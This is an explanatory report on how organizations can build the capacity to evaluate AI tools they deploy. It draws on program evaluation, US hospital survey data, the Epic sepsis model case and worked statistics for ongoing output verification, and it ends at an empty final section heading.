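# Building the capacity to evaluate AI tools: lessons from program evaluation

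## What is evaluation capacity, and why does it matter for AI tools?

Evaluation capacity is an organization's ability to carry out sound evaluations and use what they show. The idea comes from program evaluation, the systematic study of whether staff carry out a program as planned, what the program achieves and how to improve it. For more than two decades, public agencies, charities and their funders have tried to build this ability in organizations that run schools, clinics and social services, with uneven results. Deploying organizations, meaning those that use an AI tool in their own work, whoever built it, now need to build a similar ability. For example, a hospital or benefits agency that lets an AI tool flag patients or write letters needs someone to keep checking whether the output is right, and managers who act when it is wrong.

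### Program evaluation, and the capacity to do it

The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo piloted Letrus, an AI platform that gives students feedback on their essays. Bruno Ferman, Flavio Riva and Lycia Silva e Lima ran a randomized evaluation alongside the pilot. Because access to the platform was assigned at random, they could attribute later differences between the groups to Letrus. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues) reports that students who used it wrote more essays, received better feedback, worked more with their teachers one to one and scored higher on national writing tests. Counting the essays and judging the feedback is process evaluation, which checks whether the program runs as intended, while comparing the test scores is outcome evaluation. *Building Evaluation Capacity in Government and Nonprofit Agencies* (Fyffe, 2019) notes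 that a good evaluation usually includes both. Based on the results, the state expanded Letrus statewide.

Evaluation capacity is what an organization needs to run a study like that itself, and commissioning one from outside researchers may not build it. James Bell Associates' *Building Evaluation Capacity in Human Service Organizations* (2013), a brief for the US Children's Bureau, treats knowledge of methods as essential but insufficient, because staff also need the motivation to evaluate and the organization has to learn from the results. For example, many of the staff who evaluate asthma programs in US state and local health departments have backgrounds in epidemiology or research and already have some of the technical skills, but *Evaluation Resources for Asthma Programs and Beyond* describes them as often unfamiliar with the setting in which they have to apply those skills.

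Bourgeois and Cousins (2013), in *Understanding Dimensions of Organizational Evaluation Capacity*, divide evaluation capacity into the capacity to do evaluation and the capacity to use it. They based this division on interviews with evaluation experts, evaluators and decision makers around the Canadian federal government, most of whom focused on the capacity to do evaluation. Bourgeois and Cousins suspect that this is because staffing and budgets are easier to control than whether a senior manager changes course. Other researchers define evaluation capacity differently, and *Validating the evaluation capacity scale among practitioners in non-governmental organizations* notes "little consistency" in how the literature defines the term. The distinction between doing and using evaluation is still useful, because an office can grade its AI tool's output every week and never change anything as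 a result.

Evaluation capacity building (ECB) is the deliberate work of creating this ability. Most writers start from a definition in an issue of *New Directions for Evaluation* edited by Compton, Baizerman and Stockdill (2002). It describes ECB as an "intentional action system" for creating and maintaining conditions under which good evaluation and its proper use are "ordinary and ongoing practices". This is demanding, because "ordinary" means that evaluation is part of somebody's normal job rather than a special project, and "ongoing" means that it has no end date. The definition also covers the "uses" of evaluation. Bailey, McKegg and colleagues (2016), in *Successful NGO evaluation cultures*, a literature scan for a New Zealand government agency, see this as its real significance because it took ECB beyond training people to run studies.

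The Oklahoma Department of Human Services came close to this in a program to recruit foster and adoptive families. James Bell Associates report that it set up an internal team of evaluation staff and agency managers, who met every month to coordinate data collection, evaluation and the sharing of results. The meetings brought together the people producing the findings and some of the people who could act on them.

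Later writers have kept the core of the 2002 definition of evaluation capacity building (ECB). *Evaluation capacity building in theory and practice* (Goodyear, Mansori and colleagues, 2024) reviews three of the best-known ECB models and finds that all of them refer to that definition and aim to make evaluation part of everyday work. It also finds disagreement about what counts as ECB. When staff learn evaluation skills by helping with a single study, some scholars call that ECB and others consider it only related. Bourgeois and Cousins take the stricter view that ECB is "ongoing rather than episodic or event-driven".

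### A single assessment and continuing checks

Suppose a public benefits office uses an AI tool to draft 20,000 replies a month to people who ask about their payments. Before buying the tool, the office had experienced caseworkers grade 300 drafts against the benefit rules. They found 288 correct, or 96 percent, and the office signed the contract. A one-off assessment like this is a single evaluation, usually done before purchase or launch, with no plan to repeat it.

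If 4 percent of replies are wrong, 800 people a month get a wrong deadline or income limit. Then the government raises the income limit in April, the vendor moves the tool to a newer model in May, and over the summer more people write in languages that the 300 test questions didn't cover. A change in a tool's performance after launch is called drift, whether it comes from the model, the inputs or the users. Suppose drift doubles the error rate to 8 percent. The office now sends 1,600 wrong replies a month, while its files still show 96 percent accuracy. If it takes six months of complaints to find out, 4,800 more people will have received a wrong answer than the purchase test implied.

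Output verification means checking what the tool produced in real use against a standard of correctness. Ongoing verification repeats this on a schedule for as long as the office uses the tool, with a set response to bad results. In the benefits office, a caseworker might grade a random sample of each month's replies against that month's rules. If more than an agreed number are wrong, staff read every draft in full before sending it until they find the cause. Agreeing on the response beforehand connects doing the evaluation to using its results, because otherwise a manager could explain away a bad score.

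A single round of testing is less reliable than it looks, even on the day of purchase. Abrol and colleagues point out that generative AI models can produce different outputs for the same input, so a tool that does well in one round may do less well in the next. They also note that vendors constantly refine most commercial models. They advise repeating the test and looking at how much the scores vary as well as how high they are.

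### Four levels of evaluating an AI tool

"Evaluation" means different things to a software engineer and to an economist who runs trials, and the confusion causes practical problems. The Agency Fund (2025), a philanthropic funder of technology for poorer countries, describes technology organizations that test models and products but neglect whether anyone's life improves, and development organizations that run randomized trials without first checking whether the product works. It proposes a four-level framework to address these problems. J-PAL, a research network known for randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, republished an early version, and the Center for Global Development, a think tank, contributed to a later one.

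| Level | What evaluators ask | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI produce the responses its owners want? | Do the drafts have the right rule, amount and deadline? |
| 2. Product | Do people use the tool, and as intended? | Do caseworkers work from the drafts or write their own? |
| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel and do for the better? | Do claimants understand the reply and send the missing form? |
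| 4. Impact | Does it improve the outcome that matters, at a reasonable cost? | Do more eligible people get the right payment on time? |

Abrol and colleagues illustrate level 1, which includes output verification, with a helpline for pregnant women. Experts write ideal answers to typical questions, the AI answers the same questions, and graders score each of its answers out of five for relevance, empathy and completeness. When one woman writes that her mother-in-law is angry with her, the AI replies that this doesn't appear to be a medical concern and asks for a health question. That reply scores 4, 3 and 3, or 67 percent. When another woman reports a headache, vomiting and blurred vision, the AI connects her to a nurse and scores 93 percent.

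The example also shows why the choice of standard matters. None of the three scores measures factual correctness, so a benefits letter with the wrong deadline could get full marks. Jacaranda Health, which runs a text-message service on maternal health in Swahili and English, does include medical accuracy among its criteria, according to the Agency Fund.

Level 1 is wider than output verification because much of it uses a prepared set of questions with known answers, which a developer can rerun every night. This would catch the effects of the vendor's new model in May, but might well miss those of the summer's new languages, since nobody had put them in the set. Checking real replies covers both, though somebody has to work out the right answer each time. The Agency Fund also says that level 1 concerns the whole application, not just the model inside it. An AI adviser for farmers in Senegal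 might translate a question from Pulaar to English, retrieve documents, write an answer, check it against the documents and translate it back, and a mistake at any step reaches the farmer. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* similarly recommends testing a tool that writes medical notes on summaries of consultations, not on multiple-choice questions.

### Is an AI tool enough like a program?

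Using program evaluation as a guide to evaluating AI tools assumes that programs and AI tools are alike in the ways that matter for evaluation. Both depend on people and local conditions. The results of a job-training course depend on its teachers and on which local employers are hiring. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), which draws on a decade of audits by the Eticas organization, argues that the value of a model that predicts landslides likewise depends on whether the state can get a warning from a dashboard to a village. It also describes Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Each hospital's medical team negotiates the threshold for alerts, so the same software is in effect a slightly different tool in every hospital. Program evaluators will recognize this kind of local variation as the reason a reading program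 that works in one district can fail in the next.

AI tools are less like programs in how quickly they change. Programs also change as staff leave and budgets shrink, but usually slowly enough for people on site to notice. The Agency Fund notes that developers release new AI models weekly, and any of these may end up in a tool that an office thinks it already knows. But AI tools are also faster to test, since an evaluator can put the same 300 questions to a tool again the same afternoon. Abrol and colleagues contrast this with call centers staffed by people, where it takes a long time to assess a new training course or pay scheme.

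AI tools also differ in the volume of their work. A caseworker who misreads a rule misleads only their own clients, while an AI tool with the same misreading repeats it across 20,000 replies. Galdon Clavell and Magaard audited a model that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for their risk of harm. Its headline accuracy score was high, at 0.94 out of 1, but the model caught only 73 percent of the cases it was meant to predict at the threshold that triggered alerts. Those cases, in which a child entered a program that separates children from their families, were rare, at about 3 in 1,000 children. If those rates held for all 3.9 million, the model would have missed some 3,000 children. An evaluator who visits a program and talks to a few dozen families would have little chance of noticing such an error, and the headline figure didn't reveal it either.

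Someone evaluating a parenting class can sit in and read the manual, but the benefits office can't look inside its vendor's model and may not hear about it when the model changes. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match records on individuals, but gave up because it couldn't get access. Yet Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who report that case, call the AI black box "largely a myth" because they have repeatedly audited systems from outside using outcome data, user reports and experiments. Outsiders like Amnesty may have nothing to examine, but an organization that deploys a tool has the output in its own files. The benefits office can grade every letter without knowing anything about the model. It still lacks an explanation of why errors occur and advance warning of changes, and the lack of warning is a reason to check more often.

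People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what to do. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want AI evaluation to join the impact-evaluation practice that development agencies have built up over decades, with its baselines, comparison groups and tracking of outcomes. They warn that the alternative is a "parallel bureaucracy", and that scoring a model while ignoring the institution around it measures potential, not effect. They are professional auditors who want funders to require audits, so they have a stake in the matter, but the UK government takes a similar position. Its *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) says the principles of sound impact evaluation are "no different" for AI than for other programs, but warns that AI interventions change quickly and have unpredictable outcomes.

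Others think AI needs its own evaluation methods. The Agency Fund argues that generative AI "demands new evaluation methods" because it is so sensitive to changes in models, data and instructions. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) finds current AI evaluation insufficient and calls for a science built for the purpose. Weidinger, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has also recommended borrowing from another field, aerospace safety engineering, in remarks that the National Academies published. *Beyond technical adequacy* (2025), an article in the journal *Evaluation*, takes a position in between. It draws on several schools of program evaluation but argues that evaluators must extend those theories to fit AI, because AI is opaque and changeable. In one of its cases, a European company's knowledge-management tool scored 97 percent for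 accuracy but 34 percent for satisfaction among the people it was meant to help.

Much of this disagreement comes from people talking about different levels. The UK guidance covers impact (level 4) and explicitly excludes technical testing of AI systems, though it calls that testing crucial. The calls for new methods mostly concern level 1. For the benefits office, the levels also differ in timing. A caseworker can spot a wrong reply on the day it goes out, but the resulting harm, such as a missed payment or a lost appeal, may take months to show up and will have other causes too. If the office waited for impact data, it would learn about its April problem around December.

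So program evaluation is a poor guide to how often an office should check an AI tool and what it should count, but a better guide to organizing the checking: whose job it is, whether managers listen, and what happens when the grant that paid for it runs out. Those problems look much the same for a reading scheme and a language model. This is an inference from similarity, since the ECB literature developed around programs rather than AI tools, and it is weakest where speed matters most. If the benefits office followed a routine suited to a three-year grant, with a report at the end, it would send out some 720,000 replies before anyone read the findings.

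## How much do organizations check their AI tools now?

The best figures come from US hospitals. In 2023 and 2024, the American Hospital Association, their trade body, asked in its regular information technology survey whether anyone had evaluated the hospital's predictive AI. Predictive AI estimates a risk or sorts people into groups, for example by flagging patients who may develop sepsis or miss an appointment. ONC, the US health department's office for health information technology, funds the survey, and its staff members Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues analyzed the answers in a September 2025 data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*.

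### Predictive AI in US hospitals

In 2024, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records, up from 66 percent in 2023. Of these hospitals, 82 percent had checked at least a few of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 74 percent had checked at least a few for bias, such as more false alarms for one group of patients than for another. After launch, 79 percent did some evaluation or monitoring. Fewer hospitals did these things for all or most of their models.

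| Share of hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated it for: | Any models, 2023 | All or most, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most, 2024 | "Don't know," 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | not asked | not asked | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Very few hospitals reported doing no checks. For accuracy, 82 percent had checked at least one model and 15 percent answered "don't know," which leaves about 3 percent that had checked none. The association sends the survey to the chief executive and asks for answers from the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. So when 21 percent can't say whether anyone has checked for bias, either nobody has, or the results never reached the person who runs the systems. In both cases, the hospital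 has little capacity to use evaluation.

Only 51 percent of hospitals, 2,253 in all, returned the 2024 form. ONC weighted the answers by size, ownership, region and other characteristics to represent hospitals nationally. The weighting adjusts for differences in these characteristics between hospitals that replied and those that didn't, but not for differences in how they check their models. Hospitals that never check their models may be less inclined to fill in a long form about them, in which case the true shares of hospitals that do check are lower than the survey found.

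Among hospitals that used AI models in 2024, 76 percent of those in multi-hospital systems had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41 percent of independent hospitals. A year earlier the figures were 66 and 44 percent. Part of the gap may come from the survey's wording. The association asked about evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system," so a hospital in a large chain could count a test that head office ran on patients in another city.

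Hospitals may skip local evaluation because they lack the money or technical staff, underestimate the possible harm, or believe that nobody requires it, according to researchers cited in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

Almost every hospital could name somebody accountable for evaluating its models. For predictive AI, 66 percent named a committee or task force, 60 percent division or department leaders, 56 percent a clinical decision support committee or similar, 55 percent a senior executive and 41 percent IT staff. Only 3 percent ticked none of these, while 74 percent ticked more than one and a quarter ticked four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same models, but those three groups have separate jobs. The hospital figures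 don't show whether a committee and a department head have divided the work or whether each assumes the other is doing it, though the "don't know" answers suggest that some hospitals have made that assumption.

### Why two studies of one survey disagree

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, January 2025) used the 2023 answers and found that 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. ONC's headline figures for the same year are 80 percent for accuracy and 73 percent for bias.

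The two studies seem to have started from the same hospitals. MedTech Dive reports 1,696 users in the *Health Affairs* study, the same number ONC gives for 2023. Both studies also used answers to the same question, in which hospitals chose between all, most, some, few, none and "don't know." ONC's headline figures include every hospital that answered "few" or more. The *Health Affairs* figures are very close to ONC's 63 and 44 percent for hospitals that answered "all" or "most," so Nong and colleagues probably counted only those hospitals. A hospital that had tested one of its ten models would then count in ONC's headline figures but not in theirs. The remaining 2-point difference for accuracy may come from how each team treated blank or "don't know" answers.

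Two of the *Health Affairs* authors later used this stricter cutoff explicitly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) counted a hospital only if it had evaluated most or all of its predictive models. In 2024, 65.6 percent of hospitals met that cutoff for accuracy, 52.9 percent for bias and 53.3 percent for monitoring after launch, about 5 points below ONC's shares for all or most models. This time the denominator is probably the reason, since the paper included 1,752 hospitals to ONC's 1,587 by adding those whose models run outside the records system. Almost a third of the paper's hospitals did none of the three checks for most of their models, and 47 percent did all three.

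Press summaries add to the confusion. Healthcare Dive reported that 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models "but only 61%" tested them for accuracy. The 61 percent is a share of the hospitals that used models, or about 40 percent of all hospitals, though a reader could easily take it as a share of all hospitals.

### One check or continuing checks

These figures don't separate ongoing verification from a one-off assessment. The association asked what share of models "have been evaluated," so a single test before purchase counts, however long ago it was. "Post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" covers both a monthly review and one look at the results a few weeks after launch. So the 58 percent that did this for all or most models is closer to an upper limit on ongoing verification than an estimate of it.

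*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations between therapy patients and an AI coach, suggests better questions for clinicians to ask: how often people review the conversations, how they choose which ones to review, and what happens when they find a problem. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes none of these questions. It covers generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes, separately and extends the item on post-launch checks to "accuracy, bias or impact." The American Hospital Association's next questionnaire (2026) adds AI agents, which carry out tasks such as scheduling on their own.

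Published studies of clinical AI suggest less oversight than the hospitals' own answers do. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reported in November that a review of 12 studies had found none with a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil, a doctor who runs a health AI company, doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the studies were chosen. The article also calls monitoring after launch "entirely absent," which treats missing reports as missing oversight. Researchers often write up a project soon after launch, before there is much monitoring to describe. The finding is good evidence that hospitals have few published examples to copy, but weak evidence about what hospitals do.

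*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a project at six hospitals. Its software runs AI models on medical images inside the hospital, shows the results in clinicians' usual viewer, and records their feedback against the exact version of the model. At one center, models that read images of the heart's arteries completed 515 of 607 jobs, and the failures came from studies that lacked the necessary views. Clinicians gave 638 ratings, and 78.1 percent were positive. A positive rating doesn't prove that the reading was right, but a hospital with this log would at least notice if ratings dropped after an update. The project's developers found that the main constraint was this kind of infrastructure rather than the accuracy of the models.

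Evidence about patients' health is much scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Those 3 were impact evaluations, level 4 in the Agency Fund's framework. The search would miss a hospital's private checks of its own output. But a hospital that buys one of the other 1,354 devices can't treat FDA clearance as evidence that patients do better, so its own checks matter more.

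### Charities and social enterprises

Hospitals are large and employ many experts, but *How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026) describes interviews with much smaller organizations that use AI in health, justice and social protection. Fuletra and You, who thank 11 organizations for taking part, work at IDinsight, a global development research organization that is expanding the Agency Fund's guidance on the four levels. They found that teams rarely work through the levels in order and instead begin with whatever could make the project fail. RightWalk Foundation, which built an AI agent to help people use a government apprenticeship portal, wanted to know first whether anyone would engage with it. Cliniva, a women's health provider, took a prototype WhatsApp chatbot straight to users instead of rigorously grading its answers.

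Starting with the riskiest question makes sense when money is short, and most of the teams also ran some checks on the underlying model. But a team can choose the wrong risk. For example, users can tell Cliniva whether they like its chatbot, but they would have trouble noticing when its medical advice is wrong.

The organizations depend on experts to judge their AI tools' outputs. At Intelehealth, which provides telemedicine in places without doctors, physicians until recently reviewed most of the diagnoses and treatments that its AI tool suggested. It's now beginning to use AI graders, which are AI models trained on those reviews to judge the tool's outputs. Intelehealth also tracks how much doctors edit or override the AI. This takes little extra work because the doctors make the corrections anyway, but a drop in corrections could mean either that the tool improved or that doctors stopped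 reading carefully. The teams described expert review as slow, costly and hard to expand, but unavoidable in fields like medicine and law.

The 11 organizations that Fuletra and You interviewed measured impact mostly through early signs. Pinky Promise, a reproductive health service, tracks whether patients take their medication and whether their symptoms clear up, while Adalat AI, which works on court backlogs, uses productivity as a proxy for better justice. Fuletra and You explain that the real outcomes take years, during which the tool keeps changing, and that small organizations can seldom afford a long trial. The interviews describe how organizations check their tools, which the hospital survey doesn't, but they can't show how common checking is because they cover only 11 organizations that agreed to talk about evaluation.

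### Is checking keeping up?

Between 2023 and 2024, hospitals increased their checking of predictive AI faster than their use of it. The share of all hospitals using it rose by 5 percentage points, while the share that used it and had checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from roughly 42 to 50 percent.

Generative AI has spread much faster since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The paper describes this as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 rate covers only tools built into the records system. Use of those tools rose from 31.5 to 61 percent, nearly doubling in a year. The paper doesn't cover evaluation, so the newest national figures on checking are still for predictive models in 2024.

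The hospitals that check most thoroughly weren't generally the first to adopt generative AI. Everson and colleagues found that 40 percent of hospitals that did all three kinds of check for most of their predictive models already used generative AI in 2024, and another 40 percent planned to within a year. Among those that did only one kind, 61 percent already used it. The more thorough hospitals may have been taking time to prepare, or they may have had different records vendors, which strongly affect adoption.

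Government use is growing quickly too. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA* reports an analysis of US health agencies by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, the number of AI uses grew by 148 percent at the FDA and 87 percent at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Many of these systems weren't yet in operation, and the figures don't measure how many the agencies checked.

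The work of checking, however, grows mainly with the number of different AI tools rather than the amount of output. The benefits office can estimate its error rate from a random sample, and grading 300 letters gives about as precise an estimate for 40,000 letters as for 20,000. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with at least one of the 16 listed uses of AI had 9.4 on average, and each use needs its own sample and someone who knows what a correct answer looks like.

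## How do ongoing checks work, and what do they catch that a single assessment misses?

Ongoing checks can catch two problems that a single assessment misses. A tool's performance can start to drift within weeks of the assessment, and some tools perform poorly from the start on a measure that nobody applied before launch.

### What changes after launch

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways the data around a predictive model can change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any one input doesn't, as when people began writing to the benefits office in new languages over the summer. In a label shift, the mix of right answers changes. After a factory closure, for instance, far more of the people asking about a payment might qualify for it. In concept drift,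 the right answer to the same question changes, as it did when the government raised the income limit in April.

These changes call for different checks. The office can spot new languages by counting them, without grading any letters. Counting would miss April's problem, because people were asking the same questions as in March. Only someone who knew the new limit and read the replies would notice it. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch, and they describe existing monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive.

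The vendor can change the tool too. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks that it had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, to cut delays, and it reversed this on April 7. On March 26 it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant lost track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt code quality, and it removed the instruction on April 20.

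Anthropic had tested its changes before release, but the bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. The instruction passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3 percent drop. At first, staff found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The company says users' specific, reproducible reports helped it find the causes. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had canceled their subscriptions by then.

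An organization that logged only the model's name would have missed the first two changes, because users still had the same models. Rerunning a fixed set of its own coding tasks every week might have given it dated evidence of a decline. Those tests would probably still have missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, so the organization would also have needed to look at real work.

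Users change as well. Suppose 4 percent of the benefits office's drafts are wrong, as in the purchase test, and caseworkers correct half of the bad ones before sending. Then 2 percent of the letters sent are wrong, or 400 a month. If the caseworkers come to trust the tool and stop reading closely, the figure rises to 4 percent, or 800 letters, although the tool hasn't changed. So the office should grade the letters it sends, not only the drafts.

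In medicine, staff responses to a tool can also distort the records that evaluators use to check it. If a nurse gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient never develops sepsis, a correct alert looks like a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such actions confounding medical interventions. A letter about benefits is easier to judge, because evaluators can check it against a rule that stays the same whatever the caseworker does next.

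### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages organs. Epic Systems, a large vendor of health records software, sold a model that scored every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's records from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

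The records covered 38,455 hospitalizations, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 percent. The model missed 1,709 of those cases (67 percent) even though it raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalizations. Only about 12 percent of the alerts were correct. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition above one who doesn't, so random scoring would give 0.5.

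Most of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way partly learns to predict what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use and excluded scores recorded after a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one.

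Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that attending physicians and nurses should use a higher alert threshold to reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would do that, but it would also miss more than 67 percent of cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

The model had probably been this weak at Michigan since the hospital switched it on, so the result isn't evidence of drift. A local check in the first month could have shown the weakness. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports outside tests of the same model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so a good result at one hospital was little guide to how the model would perform at the next.

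Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 inpatient encounters at four health systems while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, and at those thresholds only 13 to 26 percent of alerts were right. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally, but their study covers only the period just after each launch, so it can't show whether the performance lasted.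 More than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Defining an error

Epic and Michigan disagreed about what counted as sepsis, and a benefits office can have a similar disagreement about what counts as a wrong letter. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose settling such questions before choosing any metric. In context specification, evaluators ask the people who run, use or are affected by a tool what matters to them, then turn each concern into something definable and observable. They record the results in a "Context Brief," along with the workflow, the decisions at stake and what remains unknown.

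Holmes and colleagues illustrate their process with a rail operator that wants AI to rank job applicants. Managers ask whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework, which becomes a measure of productivity. They also ask whether it shifts liability to frontline workers, which becomes a question about accountability. Evaluators can answer some questions from the tool's output, but others require watching people use it, since recruiters may default to the names at the top of the list. Holmes and colleagues offer no evidence yet that organizations following the process evaluate AI tools better.

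The benefits office could define a letter as wrong if it gives the wrong rule, amount or deadline, or if it omits something the claimant needs in order to act, such as the right to appeal. Before settling on that list, someone should read a few hundred real letters and sort the mistakes by type. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that this manual error analysis is usually the most important part of an evaluation, and that teams skip it and use ready-made scores for qualities like "helpfulness" instead.

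Written criteria also make graders more consistent. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had pairs of AI models rate how serious omissions from clinical notes were. Without a written rubric, agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a rubric it was 0.66, although the models and items were also different.

### Drawing the sample

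A random sample of the month's letters is the only part of the routine that gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate. Complaints give a biased estimate because people who don't notice a wrong deadline don't complain. However, a random sample contains few of the cases where errors are most likely or most harmful. If a tenth of the office's 20,000 letters are in languages other than English, a random sample of 300 will include about 30 of them.

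So the office should also draw extra letters from risky groups, and then weight the results. Suppose it grades 200 English letters and finds 4 wrong (2 percent), and grades 100 letters in other languages and finds 10 wrong (10 percent). Pooling them gives 14 out of 300, or 4.7 percent, which is too high because the harder letters are over-represented in the sample. If 90 percent of all letters are in English, the right estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 percent. The office should report the rate for each group as well, because the overall figure doesn't show that letters in other languages are five times as likely to be wrong as English ones.

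*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes more refined versions of this method. Their software can assign more review time to groups where errors vary most, or to letters on which an AI grader reports low confidence. The estimate stays valid as long as the office knows each letter's chance of selection and corrects for it.

### Comparing the result with a threshold

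Suppose first that the office grades 300 random letters and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of drawing 300 correct letters would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is 0.99 percent. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1 percent, or 200 wrong letters a month. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this bound.

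The purchase test found 12 errors in 300 letters, which is compatible with a true error rate of about 2.3 to 6.9 percent. At 20,000 letters a month, that would mean roughly 460 to 1,400 wrong letters.

Detecting a change takes more work than measuring a level. To detect a rise from a known rate *p₀* to a higher rate *p₁*, the office needs a sample of

n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

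The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 percent (a one-sided test), and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise (80 percent power). For a rise from 2 to 4 percent, the top line is 0.230 + 0.165 = 0.395. Dividing by 0.02 gives 19.76, and squaring that gives about 390 letters. At five minutes each, they take 32.5 hours.

| Known error rate | Rise to detect | Letters to grade | Hours at five minutes each |
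|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | to 8% | about 190 | 16 |
| 2% | to 4% | about 390 | 32.5 |
| 1% | to 2% | about 790 | 66 |
| 2% | to 3% | about 1,400 | 117 |

Better tools therefore require more grading to monitor, because their errors are rarer. The table also applies only if the office knows its starting rate. If it only has an estimate from one earlier sample, it needs about 900 letters in each period to detect the same rise from 2 to 4 percent. Continuing to grade in quiet months helps because every month adds to the baseline.

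With 390 letters, the office should expect about 8 errors in a normal month and can set its alarm at 13. If the error rate doubled, the monthly check would miss it about one month in five. If the higher rate persisted, the chance of missing it two months in a row would be only about 4 percent, whereas a one-off assessment has only one chance to catch it.

Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate, run every month for a year, has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changes. Merad and colleagues recommend a confidence sequence, a set of limits that start wider so that the total chance of a false alarm stays fixed however often the office checks. This method takes longer to detect real changes.

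Dolin and colleagues add a separate margin for acceptable decline, which clinicians choose in advance, and test whether accuracy has fallen by more than that. The margin matters because, with a big enough sample, almost any tool will show some change, and most of the changes won't matter. They also want the test to look for groups in which errors concentrate. Their framework covers only predictive models, and they acknowledge that the correct answers needed for the test are often late, costly or missing.

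### Responding and recording

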